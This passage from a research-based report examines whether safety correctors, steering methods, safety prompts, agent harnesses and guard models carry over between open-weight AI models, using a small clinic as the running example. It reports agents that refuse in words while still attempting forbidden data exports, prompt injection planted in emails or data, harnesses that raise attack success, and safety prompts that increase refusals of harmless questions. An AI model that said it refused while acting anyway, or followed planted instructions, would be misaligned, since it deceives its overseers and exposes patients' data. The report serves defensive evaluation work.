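Gomes compares weights to encryption software, which the United States failed to contain with export rules in the 1990s because code is so easy to copy. This is a strong argument against trying to restrict a model that is already public, but a much weaker one for an unreleased model, which its developer can withhold. Because a release can't be undone, waiting three months to publish keeps more options open. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it.

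Delaying a release leaves defenders without the model in the meantime, and achieves very little if another developer releases something similar. How much these drawbacks matter depends on the kind of harm. In computer security, a model that finds a weakness may help the owner fix it within days, but in Amodei's biological example the defence could take years. Gomes also accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks when capabilities are extreme.

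Testing before release would help developers tell these cases apart, but it can only measure a model with the tools available at the time. Scaffolding keeps improving, and people can add newer versions to weights they have already downloaded. A model that passed its tests could therefore become more dangerous without any change to its weights, and the developer would have no way to recall the downloaded copies.

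## Whether correction and steering tools carry over from one model to another

Adding scaffolding to weights that people have already downloaded takes little work only if code built for one model also works on others. If the clinic had to build a new corrector every time it changed models, it probably wouldn't use one. Most tests cover single answers in chat, where correction and steering have carried over fairly well. Tests on agents that use tools are newer, and their results vary much more from model to model.

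### A corrector trained once

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, built a corrector model on the idea that improving an answer is easier than writing a good one from scratch. The work had four steps:

1. Several open models, including Alpaca, Vicuna and the smaller Llama 2 chat models, answered about 27,000 questions.
2. GPT-4, Llama-2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, and left good answers alone. This produced about 50,000 examples, each with a question, an original answer and a corrected answer.
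3. The researchers trained a small model to copy answers unchanged, then trained it to turn original answers into corrected ones.
4. They placed this small model, Aligner, after other models. It receives the question and the first model's answer, and writes the version that the user sees.

Training adjusts the corrector's weights, φ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(φ) = −E[log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x)]

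Here x is the question, y_o is the original answer and y_c is the corrected one. μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x) is the probability the corrector assigns to the corrected answer, and E is an average over all examples. The first model's weights don't appear in the formula, so the corrector doesn't need them.

Once the two models work together, the probability that the user receives a particular answer y_c is

π′(y_c | x) = Σ_k μ_φ(y_c | y_k, x) × π_θ(y_k | x)

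where π_θ(y_k | x) is the probability that the first model writes answer y_k, and the sum covers every answer it might write. Suppose the first model writes a rude answer 30% of the time and a polite one 70% of the time. The corrector turns the rude answer into a good one 80% of the time, and the polite answer 95% of the time. The user then gets the good answer 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 90.5% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) A different first model would produce a different mix of answers, perhaps with mistakes the corrector has never seen, so the formula doesn't guarantee equally good results.

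Ji and colleagues tested Aligner on 11 models without retraining it for any of them, including open models such as the Llama 2 chat models and closed ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The 7-billion-parameter version improved helpfulness by an average of 68.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. These percentages appear to be net win rates, meaning the share of answers that got better minus the share that got worse. The helpfulness figure comes from two sets of ordinary dialogue. On the two sets of questions used to measure harmlessness, helpfulness rose by only 21.9%.

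The averages combine very different results for different models. On one set of harmful questions, Aligner improved the harmlessness of Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, by 70.7%. The gain for Llama-2-70B-Chat, which was already fairly safe, was 4.1%, and its answers became slightly less helpful.

Six of the 11 models had also supplied original answers for the training examples, so they were not a clean test of transfer. Averaging the published harmlessness figures gives a gain of 29.7% for those six and 16.7% for the other five. Part of the difference is probably because the five include some of the safest models. Harmlessness still improved on all five, which is reasonable evidence that the corrector learned something general.

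*Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later found that Aligner, an older corrector, could make newer models' answers safer. The study used it to correct answers from raw versions of Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants. An automated judge compared the answers with reference answers for harmlessness. With Aligner, the win rate rose from 47% to 88% for Llama-3-70B, from 48% to 88% for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 38% to 82% for Gemma-2-27B. Scores on ArenaHard, a test of difficult requests, fell slightly for all three.

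Aligner also adds a second model that must process every answer. Ji and colleagues left multi-turn conversations to future research, which is a significant gap for a clinic whose patients send follow-up messages.

### Calling a corrector only when an answer needs one

Correcting every answer wastes computation on good answers and may make them worse. In *Aligners*, Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training small classifiers, called inspectors, to decide which corrector to use. They built separate inspectors and correctors for ethics, factual accuracy and helpfulness. An inspector scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the matching corrector rewrites it if the score is below 0.5. All the inspectors then score the new version, because fixing one fault can also fix or cause another.

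Falcon-40B wrote all the training examples, but the correctors worked about equally well on Llama 2. On four categories of harmful question, GPT-4 chose the corrected answer over the original about 80% of the time, whether the original came from Falcon-40B, Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B. A corrector that made no difference would score 50%. This is clearer evidence of transfer than the Aligner averages, because no Llama model had supplied training answers.

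The correctors carried over less well to new subjects. They were less effective on the ten categories of question that their training hadn't covered, including self-harm and terrorism, although they still improved on Llama-2-13B's original answers. On the four categories that their training had covered, GPT-4 preferred their answers to Aligner's only 35% to 39% of the time. A clinic that receives messages about overdoses should therefore worry at least as much about which subjects a corrector was trained on as about which model it was built for.

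Correctors can also work against each other. In a simulation where two pulled in opposite directions, the system switched back and forth and still hadn't reached its target after five rounds.

### Changing the next word

SDA, short for Steering-Driven Distribution Alignment, steers the model at generation instead of correcting finished answers. Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, designed the method for open models and presented it at the AAAI conference. It requires no training:

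1. The model answers the question normally, and a stronger model scores the answer. In the tests this was GPT-4.1, and the highest possible score, S, was 100.
2. The code turns the score into a strength, a = 2 × (1/(1 + e^(1 − 100/S)) − 0.5). A score of 100 gives a strength of 0, and a score of 50 gives about 0.46. Very low scores give a strength close to 1.
3. The model starts the answer again. For each new word, it calculates the probabilities of the possible next words without the deployer's instruction (P₁) and with it (P₂). The code then exaggerates the difference: log P = log P₂ + k × a × (log P₂ − log P₁), where k is a whole number that the deployer chooses.
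4. The code adjusts the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its likeliest words. The formula is T = T₀ × 0.5^(JS/σ), where T₀ is the starting temperature, JS measures how far P₁ and P₂ differ, and σ controls how much that difference matters. A larger difference lowers the temperature, which makes the likeliest words likelier still.

Suppose a patient writes that a new medicine makes him dizzy, and the model's reply begins "You should". The clinic has instructed it to refer questions about medicines to staff. The first answer scored 50, k is 2, and the temperature falls from 1 to 0.8. For simplicity, only three next words are possible:

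| Next word (invented numbers) | Without the instruction | With the instruction | After exaggerating the difference | After lowering the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 50% | 30% | 15% | 12% |
| ask | 20% | 40% | 61% | 67% |
| wait | 30% | 30% | 24% | 21% |

The instruction alone doubles the probability of "ask", and SDA raises it much further. The instruction has no direct effect on "wait", which becomes less likely only because "ask" takes a larger share.

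Xia and Deng report average gains of 64.4% in helpfulness, 30% in honesty and 11.5% in harmlessness over eight open models. These were three Llama 2 chat models, two versions of Vicuna, and three smaller reasoning models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 rated the answers with and without SDA from 0 to 100, and each gain is a net win rate:

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

A gain of 11.5% in harmlessness could mean that out of 200 answers, 60 improved, 37 got worse and 103 stayed the same. It doesn't mean that harmful answers fell by 11.5%.

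The three averages also cover different material. The helpfulness figure matches the average for two sets of ordinary dialogue, after Xia and Deng excluded cases where the original model had written gibberish or something irrelevant. The honesty figure also excludes such cases. The harmlessness figure matches the average for two full sets of harmful questions. With no cases excluded, helpfulness rose by about 61% and honesty by 28.4%, so the exclusions made little difference to the overall pattern.

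A bigger concern is that GPT-4.1 both set the steering strength and judged the results. It didn't choose the words, so the test isn't completely circular, but human judges or a different model would have made the gains more convincing.

Harmlessness probably gained least because SDA can only exaggerate a difference that the instruction already makes. If an instruction to be safe has little effect on a model, P₁ and P₂ are almost the same and there is little to exaggerate. Gains may also have been small because a model that already refuses most harmful questions has few answers left to improve. SDA also made answers to harmful questions more helpful, which can conflict with making them harmless. When Xia and Deng tested SDA's parts separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the temperature step improved helpfulness by 17.9% but reduced harmlessness by 2.1%.

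SDA made some models less safe. For example, Vicuna-7B's harmlessness fell by 8.6% on one set of harmful questions. Aligner beat SDA by 25% for this model on the same set, although the two methods scored almost the same on harmlessness across all eight models. Aligner had learned from examples of safe answers, so it could add safe behavior that Vicuna lacked.

Song and colleagues also draw safer behaviour from another model, but earlier in the process. A small model with alignment training writes the opening of an answer, and the large model takes over once it assigns that opening a high enough probability. Harmlessness win rates rose to about 98% on all three of the raw models they tested, and scores in mathematics and programming did not fall. Some of this improvement may come from the small model writing more of the answer, since scores on general requests rose when the researchers made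 it harder for the large model to take over.

SDA would be awkward for the clinic because sending patients' questions and draft answers to GPT-4.1 for scoring would defeat the purpose of keeping records in the building. The clinic could use a local model as the judge instead, but it would have to test this setup itself. SDA also needs extra computation because it calculates the next-word probabilities twice for every word and writes a complete draft before the final answer.

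### Safety instructions on different models

Standing instructions are the easiest scaffolding to move between models because they are only text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested one on requests that a model could only recognise as harmful by combining pieces of information from a long document. The instruction told the model to consider what harm the combined information could do. The share of safe responses rose from 68% to 97% for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2.

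The side effects varied more. The refusal rate on sensitive but harmless questions rose from 4.7% to 11.7% for gpt-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2, but fell slightly for GPT-4.1. A deployer who measured the instruction's side effects only on GPT-4.1 would not have expected the increase in refusals on the other two.

Asking a model to review its own answer also has uneven effects. When Ji and colleagues compared self-critique with Aligner, self-critique improved harmlessness by 15.3% on GPT-4 and 11.1% on Llama-2-13B-Chat, but reduced it by 11.6% on Beaver-7B. Prompts taken from constitutional AI improved harmlessness on all three models and did better than Aligner on Llama-2-13B-Chat. These are older models reviewing their own work, so the results are weak evidence about Herd's proposal to have a fresh call judge a plan.

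Conduct with tools is harder to change than chat. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then tried to get them to retrieve or export data they shouldn't. The safety instruction told the model to check that each action was authorised and to explain a refusal. A different instruction encouraged the model to use its tools. The table gives the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden action:

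| Model | No added instruction | Safety instruction | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 (open-weight) | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |

The safety instruction helped all six models, and two of the three open-weight models gained about as much as the closed ones. But even with the instruction, DeepSeek V3.2 attempted something forbidden in 62% of runs. DeepSeek was also the only model that became safer when encouraged to use tools, mainly because it used them less. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why. Claude's lead also came mostly from avoiding tools. When a model had no added instruction and used at least one tool, it stayed within the rules in only 11% to 24% of runs, depending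 on the model.

In 219 runs with the safety instruction in place, the models refused in words but acted anyway. A filter or corrector that checks only the final answer would receive a polite refusal, even though the software was already retrieving the patient's records.

*SEAM* (2026) found another group of models that safety instructions barely affect. It tested agents on computer tasks that would cause harm if completed. Without extended reasoning, the open-weight models and some commercial ones completed the harmful tasks in 71% to 92% of cases. With reasoning switched on, the range was 18% to 52%. Adding one sentence about the hazard to the user's request reduced the rate to between 1% and 22% for every general model. With the same sentence added, two open-weight models trained specifically to operate computers still completed the harmful tasks in 72% and 51% of cases. The clinic might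 choose such a model because it is good at filling in forms, then find that the warning that worked on the previous model has little effect.

### Checks and harnesses around agents

Code that checks an action before it happens depends less on the model's cooperation. Cartagena and Teixeira tested software that blocked forbidden actions and removed personal data from what the tools returned. The models attempted forbidden actions about as often with the software as without it, but less personal data reached their answers, with reductions ranging from 6 percentage points for Claude to 31 for GLM-4.7. In one run, Claude recognised that someone was trying to manipulate it but still asked for four passwords and keys. It wrote in its reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. Without the software, which blocked the request, Claude would have received all four.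 Cartagena publishes this software, so an independent test would be useful.

*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu et al., 2026) compared safety instructions with code that checks each proposed tool use for missing or invalid details, skipped steps and unnecessary actions, then lets the agent correct itself. On six models, including the open-weight gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2, the code did better than the instructions by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. It recovered 19.9% of failures, with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

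This consistency is encouraging, but the test mainly measured whether agents used tools correctly, not whether they avoided harm, so an agent helping a fraudster could pass every check. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes one of the agent platforms in the benchmark.

*Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from applying a safety gate to recordings of seven models attempting harmful tasks. The gate noticeably increased refusals only for the two models that already refused more than 80% of the tasks, in one case from 84.1% to 90.9%. The paper concludes that the gate amplifies safety training but can't replace it. If that held generally, it would undermine Herd's hope that scaffolding can help most where a model has no safety training. But this gate was designed for settings such as elderly care, and it relies on signs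 such as people ignoring its prompts. Recordings also can't show what an agent would have done after the gate stepped in.

A harness can make a model less safe, even if nobody intended it to. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found that safety-trained models consistently carried out more harm when placed in systems of several cooperating agents. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that some scientific harnesses made models more compliant with direct harmful requests, while one called STELLA left them about the same or slightly safer. An automated attack that adapts its requests succeeded 2% of the time against GPT-5.5 alone, but 38% to 60% of the time when the model was in a harness. This second paper tested only GPT models, so open-weight models might respond differently.

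Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ActBench*, tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Attack success rates ranged from 10.1% to 94.4% across 15 models in one harness, but only from 73.7% to 94.4% across six harnesses with one model. The choice of model therefore made more difference, but the model in the second comparison seems to have been among the easiest to attack. The effect of the harness, good or bad, might have been clearer with a stronger model.

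Being open-weight doesn't explain the differences in vulnerability between models either. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), attacks succeeded most often against an agent running the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B, but closed models such as Gemini-2.5-Flash were also in the most vulnerable group. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) treats an agent's safety as a property of the model, the harness and the environment together. That view fits these results better than the idea that a deployer can move safety from one model to the next.

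Tone and refusals in chat therefore carry over fairly well, but safe conduct with tools may not. Safety instructions usually make general models behave more safely, but the effects vary too much to predict for a new model. There is even less evidence on long tasks. Cartagena and Teixeira stopped each run after at most ten turns, and the tasks used by Naik and colleagues need about two successive steps on average. An agent that manages a clinic's appointments for a month has far more chances to lose track of an instruction or reason its way out of following it.

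When the clinic changes models, it can start from its old instructions and correctors, but it needs to rerun its own test messages and tasks. It should record what the software tries to do as well as what it writes. The ban on changing prescriptions is easier to carry over because the operating system enforces it whichever model is used.

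## How well filters work when added to an open-weight model

A guard model works from text alone, so the clinic can keep the one it has when it changes its main model. How well the guard works depends on how many harmful messages it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. Developers and outside researchers have measured both for several well-known guards, and the results vary widely from test to test.

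### One message, step by step

Suppose a patient asks whether she can take two painkillers together. The clinic's software could handle her message like this:

1. The input check sends the message to the guard model, which labels it safe or unsafe and may name the category or rule it breaks.
2. The surrounding code acts on the label. It can refuse the message, forward it to a nurse or pass it to the main model.
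3. The main model writes an answer, which the code holds back for the moment.
4. The output check sends the question and the answer to the guard together. This can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent question.
5. The code delivers the answer, blocks it or has a model rewrite it.

Using two checks lets fewer harmful exchanges through than using one, but stops more harmless ones. In a hypothetical case where each check misses 10% of harmful exchanges and wrongly stops 2% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of harmful exchanges get past both checks and nearly 4% of harmless ones fail at least one. In practice the mistakes will overlap, especially if the same guard does both checks.

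In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe a system in which a second model checks each proposed answer, then filters it, asks for a new one or redirects the conversation. They used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils at school. They argue that most guardrails check answers one at a time and so miss conversations that go wrong gradually. They also warn that extra layers of checks can slow a system down.

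Models that reason before answering need their reasoning checked too. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a model can describe a forbidden method in its reasoning and then refuse the harmful request in its final answer. If the clinic's software displays the reasoning to patients, a filter that reads only the answer will miss the method.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Meta's first Llama Guard, from 2023, was a language model fine-tuned to sort requests and answers into preset categories such as self-harm, hate speech and sexual content. Meta has since built Llama Guard 3 and 4 on newer models. Preset categories are convenient for common problems because the deployer doesn't have to write anything. They are less useful to a clinic that wants to stop its software from discussing prescription changes, because a general list is unlikely to cover that topic.

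OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies the deployer's own written policy instead. It has no default policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025) had to supply one to compare it with other guards. Any published score for gpt-oss-safeguard therefore depends partly on the testers' policy, and the clinic might get better or worse results with its own.

*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives OpenAI's own results for its two guard models. In the hardest test, a model had to apply several policies to the same text and got credit only if it was right about all of them. The larger guard scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5-thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, a private OpenAI tool. A guard can be wrong about one policy and still block the right message, so these figures don't mean that gpt-oss-safeguard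 makes the wrong decision more than half the time.

On two older public tests, both versions scored between 79% and 83% on a measure called F1. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a guard catches (recall, R) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision, P):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard.

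### Independent tests in 13 language settings

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, compared the two kinds of guard on rules taken from AI regulations around the world. They wrote simple harmful requests, then reworded them to sound like legitimate professional enquiries. They also collected harmful answers that were deliberately close to the line, and wrote harmless versions of everything to measure false alarms. The table gives results for four of the guards they tested:

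| Guard model | Simple harmful requests caught | Simple harmless requests wrongly flagged | Reworded harmful requests caught | Harmful answers caught | Average seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 34% | 3% | 3% | 5% | 0.11 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 30% | 4% | 16% | 3% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 44% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 0.33 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 94% | 27% | 72% | 44% | 13.26 |

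The comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard, because the researchers gave it the exact rule at issue with each item, while the other three had only their fixed categories. On six older multilingual tests with more conventional subjects, its average F1 was 71%, compared with 69% for Qwen3Guard and 60% for Llama Guard 3. Reading a policy therefore seems to help most when the deployer's rules go beyond the usual categories. Zhao and colleagues' own guard did best overall, which is not surprising because they trained it on other requests from the same collection.

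Even gpt-oss-safeguard missed more than half of the harmful answers. This matters for deployers who rely on the output check to catch what the input check missed, although most harmful answers in real use are probably less borderline than these.

False alarm rates also depend on the test. Zhao and colleagues designed their harmless items to resemble harmful ones. Gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 27% of the simple harmless requests but almost none of the reworded ones. *Exstill* (2026) tested guards on items from 21 public benchmarks and found that gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless content. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 6.8% but was worse at detecting harm. The team that ran this test also makes a competing guard.

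All these rates come from ready-made test items. Filters generally do worse against people who deliberately word their requests to get past them.

### Delay and cost

In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard took about 120 times as long per item as Llama Guard 3. At those speeds, a single high-end chip checking 100,000 messages one after another would take about 15 days with gpt-oss-safeguard and three hours with Llama Guard 3. Better software would probably narrow the gap, and a deployer can set gpt-oss-safeguard to reason less. But at the tested speed, a patient would wait about 13 extra seconds for every reply, and longer if the clinic also checked the answers.

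OpenAI acknowledges that the guard is slow and expensive to use on everything. Before using its own Safety Reasoner, the company runs small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs a closer look. It also sometimes lets a conversation continue during the slower check and steps in later if necessary. The first method would suit the clinic, but the second is riskier there because the clinic can't take back advice a patient has already followed.

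A newer guard can be slower than its predecessor on a particular machine. *FinVault* (2026) describes Llama Guard 4 as faster than Llama Guard 3, but in tests by Zhao and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 took two and a half times as long. Deployers should time a guard on their own equipment before choosing it.

### Policies with exceptions

Real policies contain exceptions. The clinic might forbid advice on doses except when a nurse asks, and require an extra warning if the patient is pregnant. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether guards can follow rules like these. They paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies of increasing difficulty. The guard had to list exactly which rules the conversation broke.

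The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model produced the correct list in 38.6% of cases when the policy had about 16 independent rules, but in only 2.0% when it had about 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions. GPT-5.5, a much more capable general model, fell from 54.0% to 35.3%. When the researchers rewrote the policies around invented concepts, gpt-oss-safeguard was correct in 0.2% of cases and GPT-5.5 was correct in 12.9%.

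Much of the difficulty came from keeping track of the whole policy. The researchers also asked about one rule at a time, after working out which exceptions and conditions applied to it. With this method, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard got the full list right in 42.3% of cases on the policies with exceptions, and the smaller one in 28.4%. The clinic could do the same, but writing fewer rules would be cheaper, because someone would have to organise the policy first and a policy with 29 rules would need 29 calls for every message.

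Language models generated the conversations and policies, although experts reviewed samples. The scoring was strict, so a guard that correctly found five broken rules but missed a sixth got no credit, even though the clinic would have stopped the message anyway. The results measure whether a guard can explain its decisions correctly more than how often it blocks the wrong message. Correct explanations still matter at the clinic if the code sends different violations to different people.

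### Choosing a threshold

Many guards produce a score as well as a label, which lets the deployer decide how cautious to be. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, explain how this works in their open-source filter. Before the guard writes its first word, it calculates a number for "safe" and another for "unsafe". The code converts these numbers, z_safe and z_unsafe, into a probability:

p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

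The filter flags a message if p is at least the threshold τ. Suppose z_safe is 1.0 and z_unsafe is 0.4. Then p is about 0.35, so the filter flags the message at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones.

OpenGuardrails offers preset thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which it labels low, medium and high. An administrator could easily misread these labels, because the low threshold makes the filter most sensitive. The clinic would have to choose its threshold by trying several on its own messages, because a score of 0.35 doesn't mean that 35% of messages with that score are harmful.

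The deployer can change the threshold and the list of forbidden categories for each request, so the clinic could use looser settings for nurses than for patients.

Qwen3Guard offers a simpler choice by labelling some content "controversial" and letting the deployer decide whether to treat it as safe or unsafe. Wang and Li report that treating it as safe raised the 8-billion-parameter version's F1 from 68.9% to 82.8% on one English test and lowered it from 91.4% to 76.0% on another. The people who labelled the two tests evidently had different standards for what counts as unsafe, so a deployer who chose a setting based on one test's results could easily choose the wrong one.

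### When harmful requests are rare

Test sets usually contain a large share of harmful items, but the clinic's messages do not. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 requests are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It stops 450 harmful requests, misses 50 and blocks 1,990 legitimate ones. Only 18% of its blocks are correct. (This example is invented.)

The same filter would have an F1 of about 94% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, but 31% on the clinic's messages. It makes the same kinds of mistake in both cases, but the clinic receives far more harmless messages that it can wrongly flag.

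Published error rates can be worse than the invented ones. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), the developers' report on a new open-weight guard for answers, gives 4.9% false alarms and 30.1% misses on its weakest test. The table applies those rates to 100,000 answers, 500 of them harmful, alongside the invented filter with three different thresholds:

| Filter | Harmful items stopped | Harmful items missed | Harmless items blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
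|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold (invented: catches 97%, wrongly flags 6%) | 485 | 15 | 5,970 | 8% |
| Medium threshold (invented: 90% and 2%) | 450 | 50 | 1,990 | 18% |
| High threshold (invented: 75% and 0.4%) | 375 | 125 | 398 | 49% |
| *HaloGuard 2.0*, error rates from its weakest test | 350 | 150 | 4,876 | 7% |

HaloGuard would probably do better than this at the clinic, because the test contains many safe answers to questions that sound harmful. On a similar test, it missed 6.4% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 5.4% of safe ones.

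Catching more harmful requests barely raises the share of blocks that are correct (last column). If the medium filter caught all 500, only 20% of its blocks would be correct. Reducing its false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would raise that share to 69%.

A second guard can reduce the number of legitimate requests blocked. Suppose the clinic runs the fast filter on everything and sends the 2,440 flagged requests to a slower guard, which confirms 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the others. The clinic would then block 405 harmful requests and 199 legitimate ones, so about two-thirds of its blocks would be correct, but it would miss another 45 harmful requests. At gpt-oss-safeguard's measured speed, the second check would take nine hours of computing, compared with 15 days to run the slower guard on every request.

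The clinic can also reduce the harm from false alarms by sending flagged messages to a nurse instead of blocking them. Blocking leaves a patient with an innocent question without help. If the nurse spends a minute on each flagged message, the 2,440 alarms in every 100,000 messages take about 41 hours. That could be reasonable at a clinic where the nurse would otherwise have read everything, but a service with millions of users and no staff to read messages has to either block flagged messages or let them through.

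### Other languages

Translation changes how guards fail. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that, among guards that check agents, open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much when the language changed. The guards that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Neither problem appeared in English-only tests. Guards built for agents were the most sensitive to language, with some blocking too much and others too little. Translating text into English before checking it might help, but the study did not test this.

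Some filters fail mainly for reasons other than language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran prompts asking for misinformation through ShieldGemma-27B. The guard flagged only 6% of them in English and slightly fewer in most other languages, including 3% in Urdu and none in Igbo. It may have had no category that covered misinformation.

Developers' claims about language coverage should be read with some care. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard includes results in 14 languages, but these come from general knowledge questions in chat, and OpenAI warns that they don't directly measure how well the guard classifies text. Wang and Li say that OpenGuardrails supports 119 languages and dialects. They report an average F1 of 97.2% on multilingual answers, compared with 78.1% for the best version of Qwen3Guard. It's unclear whether such a large lead would hold up, because the paper describes no check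 for overlap between its training data and the tests. Until somebody else tests it, a clinic with patients who write in Turkish should trust tests on its own sample of Turkish messages more than either report.

### Actions that look harmless one at a time

An agent can do harm without writing anything a chat filter would flag. Suppose a clinic's agent receives an email telling it to save copies of future appointment lists in a shared folder, and it stores the instruction as a note. When it later saves a list there, the action looks routine, but outsiders can now read the list. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) includes delayed risks of this kind, in which something planted early becomes dangerous only when the agent takes a later action.

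Several newer guards check what an agent is about to do before it does it. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, express the decision as

y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, T)

where a_t is the proposed action at step t, H_t is everything that has happened so far, u is the user's request and T describes the available tools. The result, y_t, is the guard's verdict. *StepGuard* (2026) gives an example of the rules such a guard can apply. It marks an action as unsafe if it follows a harmful or planted instruction, relies on untrusted information, goes beyond what the user authorised, or substantially advances a harmful plan. Using a sensitive tool isn't enough by itself.

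Mou and colleagues tested guards on recorded tool calls from three collections. These are the shares of unsafe calls that each model caught:

| Model used as guard | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 81% | 15% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 85% | 8% | 2% |
| GPT-4o (a general model) | 96% | 60% | 100% |
| TS-Guard (the researchers' own) | 97% | 94% | 89% |

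The guards built for chat did well on AgentHarm, where users openly ask for something harmful, but very badly on AgentDojo, where the harmful instruction is hidden in data the agent reads. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call in AgentDojo, but its accuracy score implies it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. TS-Guard did best overall. Its training included other parts of ASB, so its results on AgentHarm and AgentDojo are better evidence than its ASB results that it would work on new tasks.

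A filter's usefulness also depends on how the code responds to an alarm. Some systems stop the whole task, which is frustrating if most of it was legitimate. Mou and colleagues instead send the guard's explanation back to the agent so that it can try something else. In their tests, this reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average, and agents completed about 10% more of their legitimate work when outsiders had planted instructions in the data.

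Checking each step still misses harm that builds up over several steps. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,139 sequences of actions that start normally and end in serious harm. They marked the first sign of danger and the point of no return in each, then asked 16 general language models when to stop the agent. GPT-4o did best, stopping the agent between the two points and naming the correct type of risk in 40.74% of cases. In another 31%, it stopped the agent before any sign of danger. On average, the models stopped the agent too early in 47% of cases.

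Many of the models seem to have been reacting to alarming words. When the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones, the open-weight models lost most of their ability to spot danger, while the best closed models kept theirs. GPT-4o's score may be slightly too high because it also drafted the labels used as the right answers, although a second model and human reviewers checked them. None of the 16 models was built specifically as a guard, and one that was might do better.

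Short tests can also give misleading results about the underlying model. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), another developer tested gpt-oss-120b as an agent. The model went along with something harmful in 0.9% of cases at fixed decision points, and in 47.0% of longer interactions where a second model played the other side. The tests differed in more than length, but a deployer who saw only the first figure might conclude that the agent hardly needed a filter.

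A guard that looks for forbidden actions also misses an agent's failure to take a necessary one. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) argues that existing guards seldom check for such failures. If the clinic's agent reads a message about chest pain and files it without alerting anyone, it has done nothing forbidden, but the patient may come to harm. For predictable cases, ordinary code can help by keeping every urgent message open until a nurse signs it off.

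Other approaches include GuardAgent, which turns written safety requirements into checks that a computer can run, and AgentDoG, a guard trained to judge whole sequences of actions and diagnose what went wrong. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) looks for harmful behaviour in the signals inside the model instead of in its text. This method suits people who run open-weight models, since they have access to those signals.

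For a small clinic, a guard for agents works best alongside strict permissions, because it may detect a suspicious letter that the permissions allow.

### How many deployers use filters

It is unclear how many people who run open-weight models use a filter. Mou and colleagues describe guardrails as widely adopted but give no count. Wang and Li call OpenAI's Moderation API the most widely adopted commercial tool of its kind, also without a figure. The API is a hosted service, so a clinic that wants to keep its messages on its own computers couldn't use it.

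Download counts for guard models would give only a rough idea of how widely people use them. Someone may download a guard to test it and never install it, or may set the threshold so high that it flags almost nothing. A company may download one copy and use it to check messages from thousands of people. Researchers could survey deployers about which guard they run, how they have configured it and whether it is still switched on, but they would have trouble reaching people who run models privately. Without an estimate of how widely guards are used, the error rates measured in tests can show what a filter does for the clinic, but not how much harm filters prevent across all running copies of a model.

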